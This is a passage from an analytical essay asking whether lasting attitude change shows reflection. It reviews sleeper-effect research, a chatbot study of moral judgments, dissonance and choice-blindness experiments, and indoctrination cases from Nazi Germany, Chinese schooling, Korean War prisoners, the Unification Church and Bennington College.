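Suppose a woman reads a leaflet in favour of the driving charge, and its arguments about cleaner air persuade her. Then she sees on the back page that a company selling traffic cameras wrote it, and she dismisses it. If a researcher asks her that evening, she opposes the charge as firmly as if she had read nothing. When the researcher asks again six weeks later, she remembers the arguments about cleaner air but not who wrote them, and she answers in favour.

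She may still remember the company. Hovland and Weiss found that most people could still name the source of an article when asked. They therefore proposed that the link between message and source weakens, so people remember both but no longer think of the source when they think about the issue.

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, instead treat the message and the warning as two opposing messages that people store without combining them. If each decays exponentially, the overall effect is

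E(t) = M × 2^(−t/m) − W × 2^(−t/w)

where M and W are the initial strengths of the message and the warning, and m and w are their half-lives. Suppose that both start at 10 points, and that the message has a half-life of 40 days and the warning one of 10. The effect is then 0 at first, 3.4 points after ten days, 4.7 after thirty and 2.1 after ninety. It grows for about a month although the influence of the message shrinks the whole time.

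This account also explains why the warning has to come last. A reader who knows from the start that a camera company wrote the leaflet may never take its arguments seriously, so they are unlikely to persuade her later.

### Conditions that produce the effect

Gruder and colleagues (1978) argued that earlier experiments had not tested the effect fairly. A fair test needs a message that is persuasive by itself and a warning that completely cancels its influence at first. People must then stop connecting the two in memory while the message still has some force. Participants underlined the main arguments in a text against the four-day working week and then read a warning. The table gives Kumkale and Albarracín's calculations of the results for five warnings, in standard deviations.

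| Warning after the message | Effect at first | Change by the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Note saying that the conclusion was false | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Remarks meant to provoke resistance | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| Note repeating the conclusion and calling it wrong | 0.15 | +0.23 |
| Provoking remarks and the first note | 0.07 | +0.44 |
| Provoking remarks and the longer note | −0.02 | +0.39 |

Agreement rose most in the groups where the warning had most fully cancelled the message's initial effect. The columns add up to between 0.37 and 0.51 for every group, so all five ended up at a similar level, as expected if the warnings had worn off. By then, no more than 6% of readers in any group remembered the warning. But some of the pattern may be chance, because a group that happens to score low the first time will tend to score higher the next time. Kumkale and Albarracín found the same pattern across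 many studies and accept that it may be a statistical necessity.

Pratkanis and colleagues ran 16 computerised experiments in which people read many short messages in a single session, with delays of only minutes. Of 26 tests for a sleeper effect, five were statistically significant, and in four of those the warning came after the message. One experiment with product reviews found a clear effect (0.31), but a near-exact repetition found almost none (0.04). A seventeenth experiment repeated Gruder's procedure over six weeks. Agreement grew when the warning came after the full-length message (0.30) but not when it came before (−0.08).

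Two years earlier, the same four psychologists had used the sleeper effect as a cautionary example. In *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986), they described how researchers keep revising their procedures until they get the result their theory predicts, and then generalise from it too widely. The computerised experiments also went through many revisions. The seventeenth experiment is more convincing because another team had already settled its procedure.

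Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 sets of data, with an average delay of 18 days before the first follow-up. These were the average changes over time, in standard deviations:

| What people received | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Message from a trusted source | −0.21 |
| Message alone | −0.11 |
| Message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

Agreement with distrusted messages rose no more than agreement among people who had read no message, so the overall result is only a relative sleeper effect. An absolute effect appeared when the warning came last and people were motivated and able to think about the message. Under those conditions, agreement rose by about 0.25, significantly more than among people who had read no message. That estimate comes from a small part of the data, and a typical group had only 27 people.

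Fiction may have a similar effect without any explicit warning. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, reported that a story's claims about the real world influenced readers more after two weeks than right after reading. Readers may at first discount a claim because it comes from a story, and later remember the claim but forget where it came from.

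### The chatbot study of moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* also reports an effect that strengthened over two weeks. Its 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change their judgment of four of the acts, and for the other four it discussed a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants gave a third rating.

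On the study's index of persuasion, the gap between persuasive and neutral conversations barely grew, from 0.107 to 0.128, because the index rose after both. It rose by 0.071 after persuasive conversations and by 0.050 after neutral ones, so the increase without persuasion was about 70% as large as the increase with it. These figures leave out two outliers, and the paper gives no result that includes them.

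The index can also count ordinary drift as persuasion. The chatbot argued for a lower rating when a person's first rating was above 5 and for a higher one when it was below 5. People who give a high or low rating tend to move towards the middle when they answer again, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing. But for neutral conversations, the index counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so subtracting the neutral score doesn't remove this drift.

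The ratings themselves are easier to interpret. All 47 people who returned had discussed at least one act for which the chatbot argued for leniency. These were their average ratings:

| Conversation | Before | Right after | 2 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Compared with neutral conversations, persuasive ones lowered ratings by 0.47 points both at first and two weeks later, a persistence ratio of 1. Even that ratio may be too high, because the acts in the neutral condition started with lower ratings. Among acts that people first rated above 5, ratings fell over the two weeks after neutral conversations and held steady after persuasive ones. The gap between the two therefore narrowed, though the paper takes this result as evidence that the persuasion lasted.

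When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average among 26 people rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, but the second rise was not statistically significant. The claim that persuasion grew relies on the reported values of Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes. For these 26 people, the paper gives 1.58 at first and 2.27 later. Those values fit the reported p-values only if they are actually the standard deviations. Dividing the average changes by them shows that the standardised effect shrank from 0.79 to 0.65.

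Real growth would also have been hard to explain by participants forgetting why they distrusted the persuasive chatbot. They found it about as convincing as the neutral one, so they had no obvious reason to distrust it.

### Losing a good reason

When the woman who read the leaflet forgets about the camera company, her support for the charge grows but becomes less justified, because she no longer takes into account a good reason for doubt that informed her first answer. A follow-up study would show an effect that rose from about zero to several points. Its persistence ratio would be very large, or impossible to calculate if the immediate effect was exactly zero. Someone who treated persistence as a sign of reflection would take this as strong evidence that she had reflected.

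Forgetting a source can be harmless, though. If the leaflet had quoted measurements she could check on the city's website, it would hardly have mattered who wrote it, and she would have been too quick to dismiss it. The warnings in Gruder's experiment were harder to disregard, since several stated outright that the conclusion was wrong.

Albarracín et al. (2017) argue that the traditional idea of the sleeper effect is too narrow, and describe a reverse case in which a credible speaker gives weak arguments. Listeners correctly judge the arguments to be weak and are not persuaded. Later the weakness comes to mind less easily, and the speaker's credibility begins to sway them.

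Persuasion seems more likely to grow with time when people think hard about the message. In an experiment by Priester and colleagues, agreement grew by 0.61 standard deviations among people who enjoy effortful thinking and fell by 0.17 among people who don't, although neither change was statistically significant. Mazursky and Schul asked some people to imagine driving a new car and to write down their thoughts about the arguments for it. Agreement grew by 0.59 among these people and fell by 0.26 among those who weren't given these instructions. Thinking about arguments may help people remember them without helping them remember a warning that comes afterwards.

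### Forgetting or further thought

These results also fit a rival explanation. People who think hard about a message may keep thinking about it for weeks and decide that its arguments are sound, whoever made them. In that case, the growth in persuasion would itself be a reflective change.

In Kumkale and Albarracín's data, however, messages without any warning became less persuasive over time. They should have become more persuasive if further thought usually strengthened persuasion. According to Gillig and Greenwald, Kelman and Hovland (1953) also found that a source's credibility mattered again when researchers reminded people of the message and its source at the follow-up. This suggests that people had not decided that the source was irrelevant. But a reminder may also act as a new warning and persuade people again.

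Researchers could test these explanations by giving everyone in the treated group the same message, then giving a random half a warning. At the follow-up, they would remind half of the warned people of the warning and give it to half of the others for the first time. These invented figures show the effect of the message, in points, under each explanation. Both assume that the effect among warned people was 1 point at the start.

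| Group at the follow-up | If the doubt faded | If people went on thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Warned at the start, no reminder | 6 | 6 |
| Warned at the start, reminded now | 1 | 5 |
| Never warned | 7 | 7 |
| Warned now for the first time | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows show that the warning takes away 5 points among people who have never considered it. If the reminder also takes away 5, people who had already heard the warning are responding as if it were new, so the doubt had probably faded. If it takes away only 1, they have probably taken the warning into account and still find the message persuasive. They should be able to say why its arguments don't depend on who made them. People who have merely stopped caring about the warning would also keep their opinion, but they would find this harder to explain.

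## Lasting change from commitment, dissonance and self-perception

A change of opinion can also last because of something the person did. Suppose a woman mildly opposes her city's congestion charge. As a favour to a friend on the council, she writes a letter to the local newspaper supporting it. Two months later, she supports the charge herself. Nobody has given her a new argument, and she may never have seriously considered the ones in her letter. Psychologists have three main explanations for this kind of change.

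### How an action can change an opinion

The first is *cognitive dissonance*, from a theory that Leon Festinger published in 1957:

1. The woman has argued for something she opposes, and the conflict makes her uncomfortable.
2. She can't take the letter back, and she can't blame it on pressure or money.
3. She relieves the discomfort by deciding that the charge is a good idea after all.

Daryl Bem's theory of *self-perception* needs no discomfort:

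1. When a researcher asks for her opinion, she isn't sure what she thinks.
2. She remembers writing the letter.
3. She concludes, as a stranger would, that someone who writes such a letter for no pay must support the charge.

*Commitment* depends on other people:

1. Her neighbours read the letter and take her for a supporter.
2. If she changed sides, she would have to explain herself and might look unreliable.
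3. She therefore goes on defending the charge, and may come to believe what she says.

In their simplest forms, the three explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | Dissonance | Self-perception | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else sees the letter | Her opinion changes | Her opinion changes | Little change |
| She already supported the charge | No change | She may support it more strongly | She finds it harder to change sides later |
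| She blames her discomfort on a stuffy room | Little change | Her opinion changes | She keeps to her position |
| She wrongly believes that she wrote the letter | Change only if she remembers opposing the charge | Her opinion changes | Little change, unless others believe it too |

Commitment, dissonance and self-perception can all produce lasting change. Festinger thought that people look for information that supports what they have chosen and play down the rest, which could preserve an opinion for years. A self-perceived opinion might last as long as she remembers the letter, and a commitment might last as long as her neighbours remember it. None of these processes requires her to weigh the reasons for and against the charge.

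### Arguing against one's own opinion

In the classic dissonance experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task had been interesting. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. Those paid $20 had a good enough reason to lie, but those paid $1 could feel better about lying by deciding that the task hadn't been so dull. Self-perception theory predicts the same result, because students who saw themselves praise the task for almost no money would infer that they had probably liked it.

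Later researchers usually varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this version with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. In nearly all the laboratories, experimenters asked some students to write arguments for raising tuition fees, reminding half of them that they could refuse and simply telling the others to begin. A third group could also refuse, but were asked to suggest other topics for a university committee to look into.

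The students who could refuse felt freer than those who were told to write (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale), but their average support for higher fees was about the same (2.60 against 2.66 out of 9). The difference in support was −0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The 1983 experiment on which the replication was based found a difference of 2.40 standard deviations, with only ten people in each group.

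Students who had argued for higher fees did support them more than those who had written about other topics. Writing the arguments therefore seems to have changed opinions, but not in the way dissonance theory predicts. The students may simply have thought of good points in favour of higher fees. Vaidis and colleagues asked for opinions straight after the essay, so their experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted.

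In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) add that much dissonance research used samples that were too small. They mainly criticize experiments in which people argue against their own views, so people may still change their opinions to fit other kinds of action.

### Toys and holidays

Freedman (1965) tested whether such changes last. An adult told boys not to play with an attractive toy robot, threatening some severely and others only mildly. Weeks later, when all the boys were free to play with it, those who had heard the mild threat were less likely to do so. A boy who had obeyed a mild threat may have decided that he didn't want the robot anyway, or he may have learned a rule about other people's toys. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it measured what the boys did, not how much they liked the robot.

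The longest follow-up is in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012). Students in London rated 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6, then made imaginary choices between pairs, most of which they had rated equally. They rated all the destinations again a few minutes later, and once more after two and a half to three years. Their ratings rose for destinations they had picked from equally rated pairs, and were still higher at the last follow-up. Ratings didn't change when a computer made the choice.

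Chen and Risen (2010) had pointed out that experiments like this can show a change where there is none. Suppose a student gives both Greece and Thailand a 4, although she slightly prefers Greece. She will probably choose Greece, and she will tend to rate it higher the next time, whether or not she makes a choice in between. To allow for this, Sharot and colleagues asked the students in the computer group to make their own choices at the end. The destinations they chose had already gone up in the second ratings, long before they chose them. The rise was smaller than among students who had chosen at the start, so choosing seems to have had some effect of its own.

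An earlier experiment by the same group, *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), supports this conclusion. People chose blindly, so their existing preferences could not guide the choice, and their ratings still changed afterwards.

The evidence that the change lasted for years is much weaker, because only 18 of the 39 students returned, nine from each group. Sharot and colleagues also acknowledge that the students may have relied on some memory of the ratings they gave just after choosing. The holidays were imaginary, so the students had no experience of the ones they chose. Vroom and Deci (1971), which they cite, found that business school graduates' inflated opinion of the job they had chosen shrank once they had experience of it. A preference that comes from choosing may last partly because people haven't tested it against experience.

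### Voting and later opinions of the president

People who voted for a president tend to like him more than other people do, so a simple comparison can't show whether voting changed their opinion. Mullainathan and Washington (2006), in *Sticking with Your Vote*, avoided this problem by comparing Americans two years after a presidential election: 20-year-olds, who had been just old enough to vote, and 19-year-olds, who had been too young.

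The 20-year-olds' opinions of the president were more polarised. The difference did not appear in years when both ages would have had the same right to vote in the last presidential election, so it was not just a result of being a year older. *Sticking with Your Vote* (2009), the published version of the paper, reports that polarisation was two to three times as high among people who had been eligible to vote as among comparable people who had not.

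Dissonance could explain this, since someone who voted for a president has a motive to view his record favorably. But the right to vote may also have led 18-year-olds to follow the campaign and think harder about the candidates, and campaigns had more reason to contact them. In that case, some of the lasting difference could come from reflection. The comparison can't separate the effect of voting from the other effects of being allowed to vote.

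In *Correcting Mistakes*, Elinder (2009) used the same voting-age comparison in Sweden and the United States but looked at opinions just before elections. He found no effect. Perhaps the earlier result was a fluke, or perhaps people reconsider their opinion of a politician when they are about to vote again. If they do, a follow-up midway between elections would make the opinion look more settled than it is.

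### Defending an answer one never gave

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, changed people's opinions without giving them any argument. At Lund University in Sweden, participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. One statement said that the state should take over responsibility for schools from local councils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. Without the participant's knowledge, the tablet had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had disagreed now appeared to agree.

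Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, but they accepted about half of the altered ones as their own. This failure to notice is called *choice blindness*. Half of the participants only had to read out and confirm their answers. The others also had to explain them, so many of them gave reasons for an opinion they had never expressed. Everyone rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

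The first experiment had 140 participants and the second had 232. The table shows how far opinions moved towards the altered answer when people had accepted it, calculated from Strandberg and colleagues' combined estimates.

| What participants did | Minutes later | A week later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the answer | 19.6 points | 10.5 points | 54% |
| Confirmed it and gave reasons | 30.3 points | 20.2 points | 67% |

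These figures cover only the people who missed the alteration, who probably had weaker opinions. Because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter, a fairer measure compares all the altered answers, including those that people corrected, with the unaltered ones. On this measure, the effect fell from 12.8 to 4.6 points in the first experiment and from 12.1 to 7.3 in the second, which gives persistence ratios of 0.36 and 0.60.

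Self-perception explains the result most naturally. Participants saw what looked like their own answer and concluded that they held that opinion. Dissonance fits less well, because a person who accepts the altered answer has no conflict to resolve unless she also remembers her original opinion. Commitment may have contributed, since participants stated the opinion aloud to an experimenter.

The effect of giving reasons is less clear. The table suggests that it added about 10 points, both at first and a week later. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the altered answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second). Looking for reasons may have helped some of them notice the alteration, leaving only the most easily persuaded in the second row. With corrected answers included, giving reasons added only about 3 points at first, which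 could be due to chance. However, people who had been less confident in their original answers did not shift noticeably more, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Strandberg and colleagues timed the explanations in the second experiment. Among people who accepted the altered answer, those who talked longer did not change their opinions more. If careful thought had caused the change, one might expect them to have changed more, although talking time is a crude measure of thought.

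This experiment is a problem for treating persistence as a sign of reflection. A student who had opposed state control of schools might explain that state control would make funding fairer, and still support it a week later. She has a relevant reason and a fairly durable opinion, but she changed her mind because a tablet moved her mark. People who gave no reasons also shifted and kept about half of the change. Persistence over a week is therefore not sufficient to show reflection.

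### Can a reason found afterwards become a real one?

Strandberg and colleagues do not think their participants were irrational. A person who half remembers disagreeing, but sees a record showing that she agreed, has two pieces of evidence about her own opinion. If she marked 20, the screen shows 75, and she trusts her memory and the record equally, she will answer about 48. Participants' answers a few minutes later had shifted by roughly this much.

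This is a sensible way to work out what she thinks about school funding, but it gives her no evidence about how schools should be funded. She can't defend her view by saying that she trusts her earlier judgment, as people often do when they have forgotten the details, because she never made that judgment.

A better defence is that the reason she found may since have become her real reason. People often take up an opinion by accident and later come to hold it for good reasons. A man might join a union because his friends did, and stay because he has seen what it does for its members. Similarly, the student might now support state control because she thinks it would be fairer.

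That is possible, and it would make her present opinion more reasonable. But a reflective change results from weighing reasons, and here the change came first. The experimenter also asked only why she agreed, so nothing prompted her to think of reasons to disagree.

One could find out what her new opinion depends on by challenging one possible basis at a time. If she goes back to her old view on learning that the tablet altered her answer, she was relying on the recorded answer. If she keeps her new view but drops it when someone shows her that state control would not make funding fairer, fairer funding has become a real reason for her view. If neither makes a difference, she may have other reasons, or she may just not want to back down. Strandberg and colleagues told participants about the alterations only after the last survey, so one can't tell from their results which of these explanations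 is right.

Asking people to explain their opinions would not establish whether a change of opinion came from reflection. According to Strandberg and colleagues, earlier studies of choice blindness compared people's explanations of altered and unaltered choices and found no differences in meaning or emotion. A good reason for a new opinion at a follow-up is therefore weaker evidence of reflection than it seems. A better test is to see how the person responds when the reason turns out to be wrong.

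### Studies that ask people to take a position

In many persuasion studies, participants say or write something in support of the new view. In the experiment on intellectual humility, for example, making up examples for the chatbot probably made participants think, but it also meant that they spoke in favor of humility. Two weeks later, some may have described themselves as humble because they remembered having spoken in favor of it.

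However, taking part in a discussion does not guarantee lasting change. Most of the change in policy opinions after America in One Room faded, but participants answered the questionnaires confidentially, so they may never have told anyone their new opinions.

Researchers can measure the effect of the statement by making it a separate, randomly assigned step. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot raises support for the driving charge by 10 points. A third of the participants then do nothing, a third write a short statement of their opinion and delete it, and a third write one and send it to their friends. If the effects after two months are 5, 7 and 8 points, writing accounts for 2 of the 8 points in the last group and the audience for 1. If the researchers had asked everyone to send a statement, they would have found a persistence ratio of 0.8 and might have credited all of it to the conversation.

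The 2 points from writing are hard to interpret, because writing can make people think as well as commit them to a position. Janis and King (1954) found that people who argued aloud for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, moved further towards it than those who did not. To separate thinking from taking sides, researchers could ask some participants to write the best arguments for and against the charge without saying which they accept. If their opinions last as well as those of people who wrote in favour of it, taking a side probably did not make the opinions last.

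Public statements also make persistence less informative about reflection. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, finding that a change had lasted raised the probability that it was reflective from 0.3 to 0.46. If a public statement raised the chance of lasting from 0.5 to 0.55 for reflective changes and from 0.25 to 0.4 for other changes, the probability would rise only to 0.37.

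## Indoctrination, coercive persuasion and cult conversion

In the choice-blindness experiment, a tablet changed people's recorded answers, and some of them still held the altered opinions a week later. Indoctrination can shape beliefs for much longer, and it gives critics of the sufficiency claim a simple argument:

1. Some beliefs that people acquire through indoctrination last for decades.
2. Indoctrination does not produce reflective change.
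3. So a change of belief can last for decades without being reflective.

A single clear case would refute the sufficiency claim, but not the evidential claim, which allows for exceptions.

### What makes teaching indoctrination

Philosophers of education have tried to define indoctrination by the teacher's method, the content of the lesson, the teacher's intention, or the outcome for the pupil, but each definition fits some cases poorly.

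| Definition by | What makes it indoctrination | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The teacher instils a belief with no regard for argument or evidence | Children learn multiplication tables by rote |
| Content | The teacher passes on an ideology | A physics teacher can forbid questions too |
| Intention | The teacher wants pupils to believe something whatever the evidence | A well-meaning teacher's pupils may be unable to question what she taught |
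| Outcome | The pupils hold the belief closed-mindedly | A pupil may become closed-minded despite good teaching |

Ivan Snook defended defining indoctrination by the teacher's intention in *Indoctrination and Education* (1972). Callan and Arena (2009, quoted in class notes from Pomona College) stress the outcome, arguing that a teacher who uses her power to instil closed-minded belief violates the "intellectual self-rule" of a rational being. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes such a believer as too emotionally invested to give up the belief.

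Taylor, in *Indoctrination and social context* (2017), also looks at outcomes but objects to the usual picture of one teacher and one pupil. She argues that a whole system can indoctrinate when people with authority in it help to make others closed-minded. Her account fits state schooling, where a child may meet the same message in every lesson although no single teacher planned the result.

The outcome matters most for the argument about persistence, because a follow-up survey measures the pupil's beliefs, not the teacher's methods or intentions. A teacher with crude methods and bad intentions may still fail to convince anyone.

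*Indoctrination* here means instilling beliefs in a way that bypasses or disables a person's ability to assess and revise them. A pupil has not weighed any reasons if the teacher bypasses this ability, and can't revise the belief later if the teacher disables it. Either way the change is not reflective, so the second premise is true by definition.

The argument then depends on the first premise, which is easy to support with circular reasoning. A researcher might find that people still believe what their school taught them, conclude from this that they are closed-minded, and then cite them as proof that closed-minded beliefs last. To avoid this, she needs some sign of indoctrination other than persistence.

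### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Between 1933 and 1945, German schools taught racial ideology throughout the curriculum. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook were about race. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for lasting effects in surveys of about 5,300 Germans in 264 towns and cities, conducted in 1996 and 2006.

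They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave at least 6 on a seven-point scale to three statements, which said that Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims for money. About 9.4% of people born in the 1930s met this standard, 5.8 percentage points more than the 3.6% among everyone else. If the comparison is fair, roughly 62% of the committed antisemites born in that decade (5.8 out of 9.4) would not have been so extreme had they grown up at another time.

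Germans born later are generally less antisemitic, which exaggerates the contrast. When Voigtländer and Voth compared the 1930s group only with other people born before 1950, the difference fell to 3.9 points but was still clear.

Nobody asked these people the same questions in 1945, so there is no persistence ratio. If half of them held such views then, most of those who did later gave them up, but if only 12% did, most kept them. The argument doesn't depend on which is true, since it requires only that some beliefs lasted.

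Men born in the 1920s were an exception, with no excess of committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that many of the most fanatical had died. Young Nazi enthusiasts often volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and fewer men of that age had survived in towns with a record of antisemitic violence. These deaths would act like differential attrition, but would hide a lasting effect instead of creating a false one.

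The surveys leave some doubt about the cause. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, and those born in 1939 were only about six when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth found that a town's radio subscriptions, cinema seats and Nazi party membership did not predict the extra antisemitism, and concluded that schools and youth organisations were probably responsible. But these reached children throughout Germany, so there is no comparable unexposed group.

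Growing up under the Nazis had a larger effect in towns that had voted for antisemitic parties before the First World War. It added an estimated 4.3 points to the share of committed antisemites where those parties had won no votes between 1890 and 1912, and about 8.3 points where they had averaged 10%. Nazi teaching seems to have worked best on children whose parents and neighbours were already prejudiced, so some of the lasting prejudice may have come from home.

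### A new politics textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced a new politics textbook in secondary schools, partly to change what students believed. It reached different provinces in different years, and students in the same province who started school one year apart could have completely different books.

*Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) estimated how a new textbook affected the attitudes of nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. It measured how attitudes changed from one year group to the next when a province switched books, then subtracted the change between the same year groups in provinces that had not switched.

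Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The effects were mostly 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the median to between the 54th and 58th percentile. Some of the students had left school nearly four years earlier, and the effects were not limited to the youngest. The book did not achieve all of the government's aims. It had no clear effect on national identity, and concern for the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction from the one intended.

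Cantoni and colleagues conclude that an authoritarian state can effectively indoctrinate students. Their evidence shows that schooling had a fairly durable influence, but not that the students held their new views closed-mindedly. The new textbook also contained more facts. It used the word "election" 120 times, compared with twice in the old one, and its readers knew more about village elections. A student who learns that villages elect their heads has some reason to think China is more democratic than she had thought. The students still lived under the government that had written the textbook, so the study cannot show whether their opinions would last without the government's influence.

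### Prisoners in Korea and Peking

During the Korean War, many Americans feared that Chinese captors could "brainwash" prisoners into becoming communists. The captors gave daily lectures, made prisoners discuss them, offered food as a prize for essays and usually held back letters from home unless they contained bad news. Estimates of the share of American prisoners who collaborated range from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts as collaboration. But *Brainwashing* (Schein, 1960) reports virtually no ideological conversion. Most collaborators were trying to survive. When the war ended, 21 of the more than 4,400 surviving American prisoners refused to go home, and most of them later left China.

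These men are a weak example of indoctrinated belief fading, because hardly any of them had believed. Their cooperation ended when the pressure did.

Foreign civilians in Chinese prisons sometimes went through a more intensive process, which Schein calls *coercive persuasion*:

1. Guards and interrogators wore the prisoner down with hunger, lost sleep and complete isolation from home.
2. Cellmates who were further along in their own reform told him day and night that he was guilty, and demanded a sincere confession.
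3. He grew close to one of them and began to look at his past from "the people's standpoint".
4. He reinterpreted things he had really done. Letters describing a trip through farmland, for instance, now looked like economic intelligence for an enemy.
5. His cellmates welcomed his progress, and his isolation ended.

This process involved thought. The prisoner examined his life in detail and looked for connections between what he had done and what the authorities believed. Chinese study groups outside the prisons even expected members to raise doubts, but everyone else then had to argue for the official view until the whole group agreed. In the terms of the elaboration likelihood model, people elaborated a great deal but had no chance of reaching a different conclusion.

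Schein estimated perhaps no more than 50 Westerners experienced the full process, and lasting conversion was rare even among them. Of the Americans who still showed communist influence on their release, several later wondered how they could have believed what they had said. Several others wavered between the two sides, and several continued to believe in their own guilt even when other Americans were hostile to them. Schein gave no exact proportions. He thought a change lasted if it fitted the person's other values and people at home supported it.

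For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the psychiatrist Lifton (1961) interviewed 40 Western and Chinese people who had left China for Hong Kong. He considered thought reform one of the most powerful attempts ever made to manipulate people, but rejected the popular image of it as an irresistible method of total mind control.

### Recruits to the Unification Church

In the 1970s and 1980s, critics accused new religious movements of brainwashing recruits. Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church invited interested people to weekend workshops, where members gave them a lot of attention and flattery. Eileen Barker studied the church's recruitment in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). According to a review in The Spectator (1984), she found that 10% of those who attended a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and that 4% were full-time members two years later. Wikipedia's article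 on the book puts full-time membership after one year at 5%.

If both figures are right, about half of those who joined had left or become part-time members within a year, and 60% within two. These rates show better how long conversion lasted than the 96% of workshop guests who were not full-time members after two years, because most of those guests had never converted.

*Psychological induction into the large-group* reports similar figures from a 21-day series of workshops: 71% dropped out after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late, which may partly explain why they stayed.

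Membership is also a poor measure of belief. A woman may leave because she misses her family but go on believing that Moon is the messiah, or she may stop believing and stay because all her friends are members. To learn how long the beliefs lasted, researchers would have had to question the people who left as well as those who stayed.

### Bennington College

The psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied a much gentler influence at Bennington College in Vermont during the 1930s. Most of the students were women from wealthy, conservative families, and most of their teachers were liberal. In *Personality and Social Change* (1943), he reported that 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate in the 1936 presidential election, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students.

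Newcomb and several colleagues went back to the women in the early 1960s and reported in *Persistence and Change* (1967) that most were still liberal. Roughly 60% had preferred John F. Kennedy in 1960, far more than one would expect from their background. Many had married liberal men and chosen liberal friends, and Newcomb thought this company had helped keep their opinions stable. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb followed the women into the 1980s in *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991) and again found their views had been very stable.

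The women may have thought politics through at college and then looked for husbands who agreed with them. Or they may have adopted liberal views because, as Newcomb observed, these brought prestige on campus, and kept them because their later friends held them too. Many other young Americans also turned towards Roosevelt in the 1930s, and the study had no control group of similar women who had gone to a conservative college.

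Bennington did not indoctrinate its students in the sense used here, since they could read what they liked, argue with their teachers and go home for the holidays. But the study shows that an opinion can last for decades with the help of surroundings the person has partly chosen. Unlike a released prisoner, a graduate keeps surroundings that support her opinion after she leaves.

### After leaving the environment

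These cases suggest that perhaps researchers should use a stricter test and count a change as lasting only if it survives after the person has left the group and can hear other views. If a belief lasts only while a group controls what someone hears, or rewards her for agreeing, its persistence is weak evidence of how she came to it. The stricter test would exclude the collaborators in Korea and most of the converts to the Unification Church.

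Suppose 100 people adopt a group's beliefs. Of these, 30 have weighed the reasons, 40 are just going along with their friends, and the group has indoctrinated the other 30.

| How they came to agree | People | Would still agree after two years inside | Would still agree two years after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed the reasons | 30 | 18 | 15 |
| Went along with friends | 40 | 36 | 2 |
| Indoctrinated | 30 | 27 | 15 |

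While people are in the group, 18 of the 81 who still agree (22%) came to their views reflectively. That is below the 30% at the start, so persistence is evidence against reflection. After they leave, 15 of the 32 who still agree (47%) came to their views reflectively, so persistence is then evidence for reflection.

The stricter test is useful because it removes nearly all of those who were going along with their friends, but it is much less effective at removing the indoctrinated. If 27 of the indoctrinated kept their beliefs outside the group as well as inside it, the reflective share would fall to 34%.

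Germany provides the best evidence that indoctrinated beliefs can survive in this way. Voigtländer and Voth's *Taught to hate* examines whether radical indoctrination shapes beliefs for life even if people later live in a pluralistic democracy. The Hitler Youth and the Nazi curriculum disappeared in 1945, and the surveys used in the study took place 51 and 61 years later. By then the people who had grown up under the regime had spent most of their lives without it.

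A defender of the stricter test could reply that the 1930s generation never entirely left their old surroundings. In towns where that generation was most antisemitic, people born after 1945 were also more antisemitic than the town's earlier voting record would predict. Neighbours and relatives may have kept one another's prejudices alive, much as the Bennington graduates' husbands and friends supported their liberalism. This probably explains some of the persistence. But neighbours of different ages shared the same town, and those who had grown up under the Nazis stood out most. The reply also makes the test very hard to apply, since nobody leaves all of their family, friends and memories behind.

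The German evidence also partly avoids the circularity described earlier. Historical evidence independent of the surveys indicates that the schools set out to instil hatred and left children no room to question it. The beliefs then lasted even though overwhelming evidence against them had become public. Someone who still strongly believed in 1996 that Jews were partly to blame for their own persecution would have heard objections to that belief over the previous fifty years.

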